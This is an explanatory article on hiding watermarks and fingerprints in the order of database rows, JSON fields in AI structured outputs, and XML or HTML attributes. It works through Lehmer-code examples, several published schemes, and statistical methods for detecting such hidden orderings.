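# Watermarking structured AI outputs through the order of rows and JSON fields

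## How can the order of rows or fields carry a hidden mark?

An order watermark is a hidden mark stored only in the order of a table's rows or a data record's fields, leaving every value unchanged. This works because several common data formats attach no meaning to that order, so whoever writes out the data can choose an order that encodes a number.

The most practical use of field order would be to trace leaks. Suppose a provider sells records about companies and sends the same record, in the text format JSON, to twenty customers. A copy later turns up on a public website. All twenty copies had the same values, so the provider can't use the values to identify the source. But if the provider had sent each customer the fields in a different order and recorded who got which, it could match the order in the leaked copy to one customer. *PEMark* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system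 of this kind. A gateway between the provider's server and the customer rearranges the fields of each response, and neither side has to change its software.

### Data whose order has no meaning

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row, or tuple, is one record, and each column holds one kind of value. The three rows below come from *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, the 1970 paper in which Codd introduced the relational model. They list parts being shipped from suppliers to projects.

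| supplier | part | project | quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The first row of the table records that supplier 2 is sending 9 units of part 3 to project 7. Moving that row to the bottom changes nothing about the shipments, and Codd made this a property of the relational model: "The ordering of rows is immaterial." He also proposed that users refer to columns by name, so that they need not remember the column order. He complained that the database systems of his day did not clearly separate the order in which they presented data from the order in which they stored it, and that programs relying on a stored order were likely to fail once it changed. But any table in a file or on a screen must list its rows in some order, and an order watermark hides its mark in the choice of that order.

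JSON has two ways of grouping values. An object, in curly brackets, holds fields, each of which is a name with its value:

`{"city": "Oslo", "temperature": 4}`

An array, in square brackets, holds values without names:

`["Oslo", "Bergen"]`

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, defines an object as an "unordered collection" and an array as an "ordered sequence". Swapping the city and temperature fields therefore leaves an object the same, but swapping the entries for Oslo and Bergen makes a different array. A program that exports a table to JSON usually writes it as an array of objects, one for each row, so the rows gain an order even if they had none in the table. Whether they can be reordered depends on what they contain, so a list of postcodes can probably be shuffled but a ranked list of search results cannot.

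AI systems produce JSON in large amounts. A structured output is a model's answer in a fixed machine-readable format, usually JSON that follows a schema, which is a description of the fields the answer must have. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, has an example in which a model reads that Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday and fills in three fields. The answer could look like this:

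`{"name": "Science fair", "date": "Friday", "participants": ["Alice", "Bob"]}`

A tool call is a structured request by a model to run an outside function with named arguments. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the documentation for developers who connect its Claude models to other software, a call to a function named `get_weather` carries two arguments:

`{"location": "New York, NY", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`

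The developer's application runs the function and sends the result back to the model. The result may also be JSON, but a server wrote it. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, cautions against confusing these server-made results with a model's structured outputs. The difference matters for a watermark because whoever writes the JSON has the first chance to choose its order.

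### Watermarks, fingerprints and what disturbs them

*Watermarking Techniques for Relational Databases* (Halder, Pal and Cortesi, 2010) uses "watermark" broadly, to mean information embedded in data to prove ownership, detect tampering or trace a copy. A fingerprint is a watermark that differs for each recipient. In *Fingerprinting Relational Databases* (Li, Swarup and Jajodia, 2005), a merchant's watermark identifies the source of the data, while a fingerprint identifies the buyer who received that copy. A pirate may dispute an ownership mark by claiming the data as his own, whereas the worst error with a fingerprint is accusing an innocent buyer.

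The word "fingerprint" has another meaning in related work on images, audio and video, such as *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). There it means a signature that is computed from the content and matched against a registry, without adding anything to the file.

Most marks for structured data change some values. Agrawal and Kiernan (2002), in *Watermarking Relational Databases*, note that publishers of logarithm and astronomical tables had for centuries planted small errors to identify pirated copies. They set selected low-order bits of selected numbers, and assume that users can tolerate the resulting errors. *NCorr-FP*, a recent fingerprinting scheme by Šarčević, Rauber and Mayer (2025), replaces values with others that look plausible beside similar records. Such errors do little harm in a large set of weather measurements. But Zhou and colleagues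 point out that even a shifted decimal place may cause a fault when another program acts on the response, so they leave the values alone and mark the order.

Halder and colleagues distinguish fragile watermarks, which are meant to break when someone alters the data and so reveal tampering, from robust ones, which are meant to survive alteration so that the owner can still show where the data came from. Database researchers have used row order mostly for fragile watermarks. The provider with the leaked record needs a robust fingerprint, because a leaked copy has often passed through other people and software before anyone finds it.

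For an order watermark, three kinds of disturbance matter:

- Deletion removes rows or fields. Someone may drop the columns he has no use for.
- Insertion adds new ones, such as a field with the date of download.
- Resorting puts the existing ones into a new order, for instance alphabetical order.

All three can happen without ill intent, and Halder and colleagues list ordinary updates alongside deliberate attacks. Zhou and colleagues also count tampering, by which they mean changing the values of existing fields. Tampering does not affect a mark in field order, because the field names stay in place. But a row has no name, so whoever reads a mark in row order has to recognise each row by a value inside it, such as a serial number. Changing that value can disturb the reading.

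### How much an order can hold

Three fields a, b and c can be arranged in six orders: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. In general, any of n items can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 can come second, and so on until only one is left. The number of orders is therefore n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1, written n! and read "n factorial".

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options, so k bits can distinguish 2^k cases. Since n distinct items can be arranged in n! orders, their order can carry at most log₂(n!) bits.

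| Items | Possible orders | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 720 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

The middle column is easier to use for tracing leaks because it gives the largest number of recipients that can be told apart by the order of one record. The weather call, with two arguments, has enough orders for two recipients, and the calendar event has enough for six. A record with seven fields has 5,040 orders, enough for a thousand customers. Capacity in bits grows faster than the number of items because the nth item adds log₂(n) bits, so the second adds one bit and the tenth adds 3.3. A table of a thousand rows could in principle hold about 8,500 bits in its row order alone.

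These figures are upper limits because they assume that all items are distinct and that the provider may use every order. The rows of Codd's tables are distinct, as are the fields of JSON objects that follow Bray's advice to keep names unique. If an identifier must come first in a record of ten fields, only nine can move, and the capacity falls from 21.8 bits to 18.5.

Nesting also reduces the number of bits that field order can carry, because a field cannot leave the object it belongs to. One of Bray's examples describes an image in six fields, one of which, the thumbnail, is an object with three fields of its own. The outer fields have 720 possible orders and the inner ones have 6, for a total of 4,320 combinations, or about 12.1 bits. Nine fields on a single level would have 362,880 orders, or 18.5 bits. Zhou and colleagues' scheme uses only the top level, so it would get 9.5 bits from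 this object.

A provider must also decide which number belongs to which customer. A simple way is to count from zero and keep a list. Li and colleagues avoid the list by computing each buyer's fingerprint with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string. The inputs are the buyer's serial number and a secret key, a private value needed to place or read the mark. They consider 64 bits long enough for most cases. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a 64-bit mark needs 21 fields, the smallest number whose factorial reaches 2^64. (They give 34 fields for 128 bits, but 34! falls just short of 2^128, so the correct number is 35.) Random-looking numbers work poorly for short records, which have few possible orders. If a hash function assigned six customers to the 24 orders of a four-field record, at least two of them would share an order about half the time. Counting from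 zero gives each of up to 24 customers a separate order.

### Turning a number into an order and back

The provider still needs a rule that converts a customer's number into an order and back. A stored list of all the orders would be practical for four fields but not for twenty. The Lehmer code instead pairs each whole number from 0 to n! − 1 with a different order of n items. It is named after the mathematician D. H. Lehmer, who described it in 1960, although the method was known by 1888. Zhou and colleagues use it for JSON fields, and *Permutation Encoding for Text Steganography* (Montañez, 2021) uses the same arithmetic to hide messages in innocent-looking lists.

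Both sides first agree on a baseline order, which for field names can simply be the alphabet. The number is then written with factorials as place values, much as ordinary notation uses powers of ten:

M = d₁·(n − 1)! + d₂·(n − 2)! + … + dₙ₋₁·1!

The first digit, d₁, runs from 0 to n − 1, the next from 0 to n − 2, and the last from 0 to 1. Each digit gives the number of remaining items to skip before taking the next one.

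For example, four fields named a, b, c and d can encode customer number 17. The place values are 3! = 6, 2! = 2 and 1! = 1. Dividing 17 by 6 gives 2 with remainder 5, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 with remainder 1, and dividing 1 by 1 gives 1. So 17 = 2·3! + 2·2! + 1·1!, and the digits are 2, 2 and 1.

| Digit | Fields still available | Field taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d | c |
| 2 | a, b, d | d |
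| 1 | a, b | b |
| none | a | a |

Customer 17 receives the fields in the order c, d, b, a.

No other number gives that order. The two lower places add up to at most 2·2! + 1·1! = 5, one less than the next place value, so they never change the first digit. Numbers 0 to 5 give the orders that begin with a, 6 to 11 those that begin with b, 12 to 17 those with c, and 18 to 23 those with d. In effect, the code lists all the orders alphabetically and numbers them from zero.

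Small numbers therefore change little at the front of a record. If a provider numbers a thousand customers from 0 to 999 and marks records of ten fields, every number is below 7! = 5,040. The first three digits are then always zero, and the first three fields stay in alphabetical order in every copy. Montañez found a milder form of this bias when he encoded a million random messages at each of many lengths. The first position in the list varied less than the later ones, though the loss of capacity never exceeded about two bits. A provider can avoid the effect by spreading the customers' numbers over the whole range.

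Montañez suggests using a randomly chosen baseline instead of alphabetical order. If only the sender and the reader know this baseline, it serves as a secret key. With the baseline b, d, a, c, the digits 2, 2 and 1 would give customer 17 the order a, c, d, b.

To read the mark, the provider runs the procedure backwards. The leaked copy has the order c, d, b, a, and the baseline is again alphabetical order. In the full list a, b, c, d, two fields come before c, which adds 2·3! = 12. With c removed, two fields come before d in the list a, b, d, which adds 2·2! = 4. With d also removed, one field comes before b, which adds 1·1! = 1. The last field, a, has nothing before it, so it adds 0. This method, called whole-order decoding, combines the positions of all the items into one number, here 12 + 4 + 1 = 17.

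## Why did database researchers mark the order of rows, and why does the mark break?

Database researchers first marked the order of rows to detect tampering. Li, Guo and Jajodia (2004), in *Tamper Detection and Localization for Categorical Data Using Fragile Watermarks*, wanted to protect tables of categorical data, such as names, dates of birth and social security numbers. Errors like those Agrawal and Kiernan introduced into numbers are unacceptable in such data. Sion (2003), in *Proving Ownership Over Categorical Data*, replaced some categorical values with others, so that a red product could become a green one.

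*Fragile watermarks* (2010), the patent on Li, Guo and Jajodia's method, describes a typical use, in which a company stores its database with an outside provider that it does not fully trust. A digital signature over the whole table would show that something had changed, but not where, so the company would have to distrust every row. Researchers could use row order to build a separate check into each part of the table without changing any value.

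### Swapping pairs of rows

The method needs a secret key and a primary key, which is the column (or set of columns) that identifies each row, such as a part number. The owner marks the table in five steps:

1. For every row, he computes two hashes with the secret key. One covers only the primary key. The other covers all the values in the row and is the "row hash" in the steps below.
2. He divides the primary-key hash by the number of groups he wants, and the remainder decides which group the row belongs to. The row stays where it is in the table.
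3. For each group, he lists the row hashes in the sequence of their primary-key hashes and hashes the whole list, again with the secret key. The result is the group hash. Because of the fixed sequence, the same rows always give the same group hash, however they stand in the table.
4. He takes some bits from the group hash, one for every pair of rows in the group. These are the expected bits.
5. He goes through the rows of the group two at a time. For a 1, the row with the larger row hash must come first, and for a 0 it must come second. He swaps any pair that stands the wrong way round.

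The patent gives an example with ten rows in two groups. The expected bits are 01 for the first group, which has four rows, and 101 for the second, which has six. The first pair in the first group is rows 1009 and 1005. Row 1009 has the larger hash and comes first, but the expected bit is 0, so the owner swaps them. The second pair is already in the right order for a 1.

To check the table later, the owner repeats the first four steps on its current rows. He then reads the bits from the pairs and compares them with the expected ones. He needs the secret key and the number of groups, but not the original table.

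Suppose that someone has changed one value. The row hash changes, so the group hash changes too, and the new expected bits have nothing to do with the old ones. Each still matches the bit in the table half the time, by chance. A group of v rows has v/2 bits, so all of them match with probability 2^(−v/2), and the check then misses the change. The patent's analysis gives slightly different figures for inserted and deleted rows, because these make the mark longer or shorter. For a group of 50 rows, the figures are:

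| Change | Bits compared | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| One row inserted | 25.5 | 1 in 47 million |
| One value changed | 25 | 1 in 34 million |
| One row deleted | 24.5 | 1 in 24 million |

The half bits come from counting a row without a partner as half a pair. If such a row is not counted, a deletion leaves 24 bits, and the chance of missing the deletion is 1 in 17 million. Changing a primary key usually moves the row to another group, so two groups should fail the check. Halder and colleagues also give a formula for this case. For groups of 50, it gives a chance of about 1 in 16 million that at least one of the two groups passes.

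Larger groups make the check more reliable but make it harder to locate a change precisely. When someone changes the whole table, the chance that at least one altered group escapes notice grows with the number of groups. If he alters one value in each of a thousand groups of 50, that chance is about 1 in 34,000. If he deletes half the rows of one such group, the remaining 25 pass the check about once in 5,800 times. Only the deletion of an entire group is sure to go unnoticed, because it leaves nothing to compare. An attacker can't easily do this on purpose, since he doesn't know which rows form a group.

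### Why one missing row is enough

Deleting a row breaks this mark in two ways. First, the group hash depends on every row in the group, so the expected bits change. Second, the pairs change. If six rows A to F form the pairs AB, CD and EF, deleting A turns them into BC and DE, with F left over. The owner never set the order of B and C relative to each other, so the bit he reads from them is meaningless, and keeping a copy of the original expected bits would not help.

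The damage stays within the group, because a row's group depends only on its own primary key. But scattered deletions can reach most groups. With groups of 50 rows, deleting 1% of the rows at random removes at least one row from about 40% of the groups, and deleting 10% affects more than 99% of them.

This is the correct result for a tamper check. According to the patent, someone attacking a fragile mark tries to change the data while leaving the mark intact, so Li, Guo and Jajodia wanted theirs to break easily.

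If a provider wants to trace a leak, a failed check would show only that the leaked copy differs from what he sent, which he may well know already. It would not show which customer received the data. Even an intact mark would not identify the customer if the provider used the same secret key for everyone. The expected bits depend only on the data and the key, so all the copies would have the same mark.

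### Using more of the available orders

Swapping pairs uses little of the capacity of row order. A group of 50 rows carries 25 bits this way, although its order could hold about 214. The patent suggests dividing each group into subgroups and using every possible order of the rows in each. With subgroups of five rows, the same 50 rows would carry 69 bits. This takes more computation, because the owner has to convert between numbers and orders.

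Bhattacharya and Cortesi (2009), in *A Distortion Free Watermark Framework for Relational Databases*, use an algorithm by Myrvold and Ruskey to turn a number into an order, which computer scientists call "unranking". Like the Lehmer code, the algorithm gives each number its own order, but it lists the orders in a different sequence and produces each one by swapping items.

Bhattacharya and Cortesi also form their groups differently, by putting together all the rows that have the same value in a chosen column. In their example, grouping a table of 14 parts by color gives one group of eight red parts, one of four blue and one of two black. As in the earlier method, the owner hashes the rows of each group with a secret key and takes the expected bits from the result.

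The expected bits for the blue parts are 10, which is binary for 2. The owner starts with the rows in order of part number: 1007, 1044, 1051, 1077. He divides the number 2 by the count of unsettled rows. He then swaps the last unsettled row with the row whose position, counted from zero, equals the remainder, and divides the quotient in the next step.

| Unsettled rows | Number | Remainder | Positions swapped | New order |
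|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 and 2 | 1007, 1044, 1077, 1051 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 1077, 1044, 1007, 1051 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1044, 1077, 1007, 1051 |

The last line is the order of the blue parts in the marked table. To check the group, the owner reverses the procedure to recover a number from the order, then compares it with the number from the group hash.

This method can put a group's rows in any order, but Bhattacharya and Cortesi use very few of the possible orders. They set the length of the mark at ln(q) bits for a group of q rows. Although ln normally means the natural logarithm, the example only works with base 2.

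| Colour | Rows | Bits used | Bits the order could hold | Chance of missing a changed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 3 | 15.3 | 1 in 8 |
| Blue | 4 | 2 | 4.6 | 1 in 4 |
| Black | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The eight red rows thus have 40,320 possible orders, but the mark uses only eight of them. This makes the check weaker than swapping pairs. In a group of 50 rows, a mark of log₂(50) bits would miss a changed value about once in 50, compared with once in 34 million for the method of Li, Guo and Jajodia. The owner could easily fix this by taking more bits from the group hash. With 15 bits, the check would miss a change in the red group about once in 33,000.

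Bhattacharya and Cortesi describe their watermark as "robust against various forms of malicious attacks and updates to the data", but by the usual definition it is fragile, because tampering is likely to break it. When a value changes, the group hash changes, the two numbers no longer match (except by chance), and the verification algorithm returns "Authentication Violated". In the part of the paper headed "Robustness", they calculate the probability that this check detects an altered, inserted or deleted row. The survey by Halder and colleagues, which Cortesi co-wrote, also lists the scheme under tamper detection.

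The scheme does survive one kind of deletion that would break Li, Guo and Jajodia's earlier one. If a customer keeps only the red parts, in their existing order, the red group is still complete and passes the check. In Li, Guo and Jajodia's table, the same filter would remove rows from nearly every group, because a hash scatters the colours among the groups. However, the newer scheme also lets someone delete all the black parts without disturbing the marks on the others.

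Kamel has also used order to protect databases against tampering. According to Halder and colleagues, his 2009 scheme marks an R-tree, an index for finding objects by their location. Each node lists rectangles, and the index works with them in any order. Kamel starts from a secret reference order and rearranges the rectangles to encode a number, using factorials as place values. Kamran and Farooq (2018), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Watermarking Relational Databases Research*, explain that the reference order can be based on, for example, the rectangles' area or perimeter.

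The number in this scheme identifies the owner, but in principle it could identify a customer instead. Kamel, however, wanted to protect the integrity of the database, and he kept that aim in later work on ordinary tables. *Distortion-free fragile watermark for relational databases* (Kamel, AlaaEddin and colleagues, 2016) pairs each possible watermark with one relative order of the rows in a group. An attacker who alters the data without knowing the secret watermark disturbs this order. In simulations, the detection rate reached 100% with larger groups. After a single attack, the method could usually identify the affected column and the type of attack.

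### What happens when someone sorts the table

Unlike a mark in the values, an order mark can be destroyed by a user who only reorders rows, without altering, adding or removing any. In the patent's ten-row example, swapping rows 1005 and 2001 is harmless because it keeps the relative order within each group. Swapping rows 1009 and 4310 breaks the mark, and the check treats this like malicious tampering. The patent's scheme allows such false alarms because catching real changes is the priority.

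Many owners sort their tables often. For them the patent proposes a separate index table that records the order of the rows at the time of marking. The owner can then sort the table freely and use the index to restore the marked order before a check. This works well enough when he only wants to know whether the contents of his own database are intact. The mark itself adds nothing to the size of the table, but he has to store and protect the index as an extra file.

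Surveys agree that these methods have a narrow use. Franco-Contreras and Coatrieux, in a chapter of *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (Sen, 2017), call them "extremely fragile" and point out that the method works only where the database software preserves row order. Kamran and Farooq conclude that schemes of this type cannot protect ownership, because their designers made them fragile on purpose. They also warn that if an owner relies on a fragile mark anyway, a thief can alter a small part of the table and then claim the whole table as his own.

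Kamran and Farooq compare methods and rate watermarks that change bits or statistics as usually resilient to insertion and deletion, except for techniques that depend on the order or position of rows. Their five types of attack do not include re-sorting. Halder and colleagues do include it, as the "subset reverse order attack", in which someone exchanges the positions of rows or columns.

### Why marks in values survive deletion

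Agrawal and Kiernan avoid the problem by treating each row on its own. They hash the row's primary key with the secret key, and the result determines whether the row carries a mark, which column contains it and which bit of the value they set. A second hash determines whether that bit should be 0 or 1. To test a suspected copy, the owner repeats the calculation for each row and counts how many bits have the expected value. In unmarked data about half would match by chance, so a much larger share suggests piracy.

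Suppose a table has 100,000 rows and the owner marks one row in a hundred. A thief deletes 98% of the rows at random and publishes the remaining 2,000, of which about 20 carry a mark. If he hasn't changed any values, all 20 bits match, which would happen by chance about once in a million. Under the method of Li, Guo and Jajodia, almost certainly no group of 50 rows would still be complete.

Sorting the rows makes no difference to Agrawal and Kiernan's mark either, because the reader can find each row by its primary key. Rearranging the columns can break the mark, however, because the hash selects a column by its number. Halder and colleagues warn that detection then becomes almost impossible, though an owner who still knows the original column names could put the columns back in order first. A thief could also remove or change the primary keys, but Agrawal and Kiernan assume that he won't,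 because this would make the data less useful.

Other methods spread each bit over many rows. *Watermarking Relational Databases using Optimization Based Techniques* (Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2006) divides the rows into partitions with a hash of the primary key, much as Li, Guo and Jajodia do, but stores the bit in the partition's values. It calculates a reference point somewhat above the average and adjusts the values, within limits set by the owner, so that as many as possible lie above the point for a 1 and as few as possible for a 0. To recover the bit, the reader measures the share of values above the point in each partition and takes a majority vote among the partitions that carry the same bit. Random deletions make the partitions smaller but shouldn't change the share much.

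Shehab and colleagues explain why an earlier method by Sion, Atallah and Prabhakar copes badly with deletion, even though it also marks values. That method uses certain rows as markers and treats the rows between two markers as a partition. When a marker is deleted, two partitions merge and every later bit moves forward by one place. To survive deletion, a method that marks values must also let the reader tell which bit a row belongs to without looking at the neighbouring rows.

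### An order mark that survives deletion

A row-order mark can meet the same condition if its designer gives up most of the mark's capacity. Khanduja, Chakraverty and Verma (2015), in *Watermarking Categorical Data*, report a row-order watermark that leaves all the values unchanged and is 96% resilient to the deletion of rows.

Like Shehab and colleagues, they first assign every row to a partition by a keyed hash. They compute the hash from the leading bits of two columns instead of the primary key, assuming that nobody can change those bits without spoiling the data. Each partition carries one bit, and they sort its rows by hash, in descending order for a 1 and ascending order for a 0. There are far more partitions than bits in the watermark, so every bit appears in several partitions. To read a partition, they check whether more than half of its rows are in descending order. They then decide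 each bit of the watermark by a majority vote among the partitions that carry it.

This method avoids both problems that deletion causes for Li, Guo and Jajodia's mark. The owner chooses the bits, so they do not depend on which rows are present. A descending list also stays descending when some of its entries are deleted. If the hashes in a partition are 90, 70, 40 and 10, deleting the second row leaves 90, 40 and 10, and the reader still gets a 1. Two rows are enough to show the direction. If a whole partition disappears, other partitions that carry the same bit can replace it.

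Khanduja and colleagues tested the method on a national geochemical survey of the United States with 287 columns, 59 of which hold categorical data. They deleted rows at random and recovered the complete watermark after removing 96% of the rows, and 57.14% of it after removing 99%. By their account, Sion's method for categorical data lost 21% of its watermark when 80% of the rows were gone. Their mark also survived when they added four times as many rows as the table originally had. A random new row is as likely to fit the existing direction as to go against it, so the original rows still determine the result.

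The number of partitions has to suit the size of the table. With too few, some bits of the watermark are left out, and with too many, each partition has so few rows that deletion can easily remove them all. In one timing test, Khanduja and colleagues split 4,600 rows into as many as 80 partitions. Deleting 96% of such a table would leave an average of 2.3 rows per partition, just enough to show a direction. Deleting 99% would leave 46 rows in all, leaving many partitions with one row or none.

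A partition of 50 rows carries only one bit, although its order could hold 214. This may be acceptable for a large table. Khanduja and colleagues designed the watermark for ownership disputes, but a seller could use it as a fingerprint by giving each buyer a different one. If 20 bits are enough to number the buyers, 200 partitions would give each bit about ten votes. A JSON object with ten fields has much less room, because partitions of two fields would yield only five bits, with no repetition.

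Sorting the table by another column, such as date, still breaks the watermark, because it leaves the hashes in each partition in a roughly random order and makes the votes meaningless. Khanduja and colleagues propose saving the order of the marked rows, registering it with the watermark, and restoring it before reading. That would recover the bits, but they would no longer be evidence of where the copy came from, because putting the same rows into the saved order produces the watermark even if they came from an unmarked copy. A seller with a different saved order for each buyer could make one leaked table appear to come from any of them.

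## What did work on XML, HTML and web-service messages show about field order?

By the early 2000s, programmers were also hiding messages in the order of fields, using the document formats XML and HTML. Both formats put names in angle brackets, called tags. XML can hold a value in two ways:

`<book year="2009"><name>Book_1</name><pages>111</pages></book>`

Here `year` is an attribute, which is written inside a tag, while `name` and `pages` are elements, each with its own pair of tags. Both attach a name to a value, as a JSON field does. The order of attributes has no meaning in XML, but the order of elements can matter, as in a list of instructions.

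### One bit for each swap

In 2001, Inoue and colleagues proposed five ways to hide data in XML. Ho and Tsai, in *Data Hiding via XPS Documents*, and Alrouh, Almohammad and Ghinea (2011), in *Information Hiding in SOAP Messages*, summarise them. Each method offers a choice between two forms, one for 0 and one for 1:

- An empty element can have two tags, as in `<img></img>`, or one, as in `<img/>`.
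- A tag can have a space before its closing bracket or not.
- Two elements can stand in either order.
- Two attributes can stand in either order.
- When one element encloses another, the two can trade places.

The recipient can read a bit from two attributes just by checking which comes first. This uses little of the available capacity, like the swapped pairs of rows in Li, Guo and Jajodia's database scheme. Eight attributes split into four pairs would carry four bits, although their full order could hold 15.3 bits.

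Alrouh and colleagues reject the attribute method for another reason. A parser, the software that reads XML, does not have to report attributes in the order they appear in the file, so the message may be lost. They consider only the element method workable, because XML software keeps elements in order.

But that order may matter to whoever uses the data. In *Integrity verification for XML data*, Nya Baweu and Guo (2007) considered using the row-order scheme of Li, Guo and Jajodia to detect tampering with XML files. They rejected it because rearranging the contents of an XML file could change the data, and marked the tags with spaces instead. So a designer has to choose between an order that software may discard and one that an application may depend on. JSON fields are like attributes in that software may discard their order, since the JSON standard defines an object as unordered.

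### One number for a whole web page

Deogol, a program by Stephen Forrest, hides a message in the order of the attributes in an HTML page's tags. According to *Introduction to Deogol*, the program turns the whole message into one large number and spreads it over the page. It skips tags with fewer than two attributes. At a tag with n attributes, it divides the number by n!, uses the remainder to choose one of the n! orders, and carries the quotient to the next tag.

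For example, the letter E has the number 69 in ASCII, the usual code for English text. A page whose tags have three, two and four attributes can hold it as follows:

| Attributes in the tag | Possible orders | Number | Remainder (sets the order) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 69 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The recipient works backwards from the last tag. He starts with 5, then calculates 5·2 + 1 = 11 and 11·6 + 3 = 69, which is the ASCII code for the letter E.

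Spreading one number over all the tags wastes almost no capacity. The three tags have 6 × 2 × 24 = 288 combinations of orders, enough for any of the 256 values of a byte. If each tag had to carry a whole number of bits by itself, they would hold 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 bits, one too few for a byte. But every tag affects how the recipient interprets the others. If someone deletes the middle tag, the recipient calculates 5·6 + 3 = 33 and reads an exclamation mark.

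In October 2002, Forrest measured the capacity of ten popular websites and got between 18 and 346 bytes. In *Sending Hidden Data Through WWW Pages* (2010), Polak and Kotulski used Deogol on twelve pages and found capacities of 53 to 255 bytes. Processing the CNN page in Microsoft Word raised its capacity from 153 to 462 bytes because Word added attributes. Even 18 bytes is 144 bits, more than twice the 64 bits that Li, Swarup and Jajodia consider long enough for most fingerprints. Web pages have this much capacity because they contain many tags, while a JSON record may have only one object to rearrange.

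### One symbol for each record

Alrouh, Almohammad and Ghinea (2010), in *SOAP message-based steganography*, came closest to marking an API response. SOAP is an XML format in which web services exchange requests and replies. In the example from their 2011 article, a customer orders books from a seller and hides the word "Hello" in the orders. Each book has five elements, which can stand in 120 orders. The two sides share a secret table that gives these orders a meaning, and part of it looks like this:

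| Order of the elements | Meaning |
|---|---|
| isbn, author, name, pages, publisher | nothing hidden |
| author, pages, publisher, name, isbn | H |
| name, publisher, pages, isbn, author | e |
| pages, isbn, publisher, name, author | l |
| publisher, isbn, author, name, pages | to be continued |

The customer's first message orders four books, which carry "H", "e", "l" and the sign for "to be continued". The second orders three more, which carry "l", "o" and a sign for the end. A program on the customer's side intercepts each message after the ordinary software writes it and before it is sent. A similar program on the seller's side looks up the order of each book's elements before the ordinary software unpacks the message.

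This set-up resembles the gateway of Zhou and colleagues, who presented field order as a new channel in 2026. Unlike Deogol, the set-up treats each record separately, so a missing book removes only one symbol. Removing an element from every book would do more damage. Without the page count, for example, the remaining four elements would have only 24 orders to represent 120 possible symbols.

### Secrecy or proof of origin

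Forrest wanted to keep messages secret, as did Alrouh and colleagues. Alrouh and colleagues count it as an advantage that the recipient's software normally deletes a SOAP message after unpacking it, because this leaves almost no trail. A provider who wants to trace a leak needs a trail. Alrouh and colleagues mention watermarking and proof of identity as possible uses but don't develop either.

Inoue's co-authors had both secret communication and digital watermarking in mind, at least later. In *Information Hiding on Digital Documents by Adjustment of New-line Positions*, Takizawa, Matsumoto and colleagues distinguish the two and explain that a watermark can record the copyright or, like a fingerprint, the destination of a copy.

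Neither Forrest nor Alrouh and colleagues report a test in which someone deletes or re-sorts fields. Alrouh and colleagues tried their method only on the book orders, where each message arrived intact. Nya Baweu and Guo did test deletion, but they used spaces as the mark, and their aim was to detect the deletion. In a file of 9,814 elements, they detected the loss of a single element in all ten trials with groups of about 50, and in two of ten with groups of about two.

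Polak and Kotulski propose re-sorting HTML attributes as a defence. Their program works out the usual order of the attributes in a page and rearranges the attributes in every tag to match. This removes any message in the attribute order without changing how the page looks, so an operator can apply it to every page as a precaution. Kaspersky's *Platinum is back* describes real attacks in which spies targeted diplomats and the military with malware that read an encryption key from the order of HTML attributes.

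### How a reader can notice the mark

Forrest thought a program would have trouble detecting Deogol's messages because web authors and their software followed no common convention for ordering attributes. However, a detector does not need a common convention if each page orders its attributes consistently. Polak and Kotulski argue that web designers develop their own habits and stick to them, which makes their code easier to read.

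For every pair of attributes that occur together in a type of tag, the detector finds which one usually comes first. It then calculates W, the share of all pairs that appear in the less common order. The same calculation works for the elements in the "Hello" example. Each book's five elements form ten pairs, so the seven books have 70 pairs. Of these, 24 go against the usual order, so W is 34%. Without a hidden message, the software would have written every book in the same order and W would be zero.

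When Polak and Kotulski filled web pages with as much hidden text as they could hold, W rose to 38–42%, about the same as for attributes in random order. Most untouched pages were below 5%, but some had 10–14% and one large news site had 20%, probably because many people with different habits had worked on it. An alarm threshold of 21% would flag none of these untouched pages, but it would miss messages that take up less than about 40% of a page's capacity. Lowering the threshold to 15% would catch messages that take up 30%, but it would also wrongly flag the news site.

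Sedeeq, Coenen and Lisitsa (2016), in *A Statistical Approach to the Detection of HTML Attribute Permutation Steganography*, monitor a single page over time. They record each attribute's position in every tag that contains it. In one example, an attribute came first in all ten of its tags, but after they hid a message it came second in five of them. They calculate the variance of each attribute's positions, add up the variances and take the square root. This gives a standard deviation for the whole page, which should rise when someone hides a message.

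Sedeeq (2018) describes the test in detail in *HTML Steganography Algorithms and Detection Methods*. She took snapshots of ten websites every two hours for a week, and used 30 snapshots of each site to set a threshold and ten to test it. Each site needed its own threshold because the values for untouched pages varied widely, from 2.4 for Stack Overflow to 6.8 for Amazon. To set each threshold, she hid messages in those 30 snapshots and chose a value between the averages before and after.

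For the website of the engineering association IEEE, these averages were 5.84 and 6.50. Sedeeq then tested five clean snapshots and five with messages that filled 10% to 50% of the capacity:

| Threshold | False alarms among 5 clean pages | Missed among 5 marked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 6.434 | 0 | 3 |
| 6.170 | 0 | 1 |
| 6.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.906 | 2 | 0 |

So a good threshold separated all ten pages, but ten pages from one site are too few to estimate an error rate. The method may also work less well on other sites. On the University of Liverpool's website, a message that filled 40% of the capacity raised the average only from 4.42 to 4.46.

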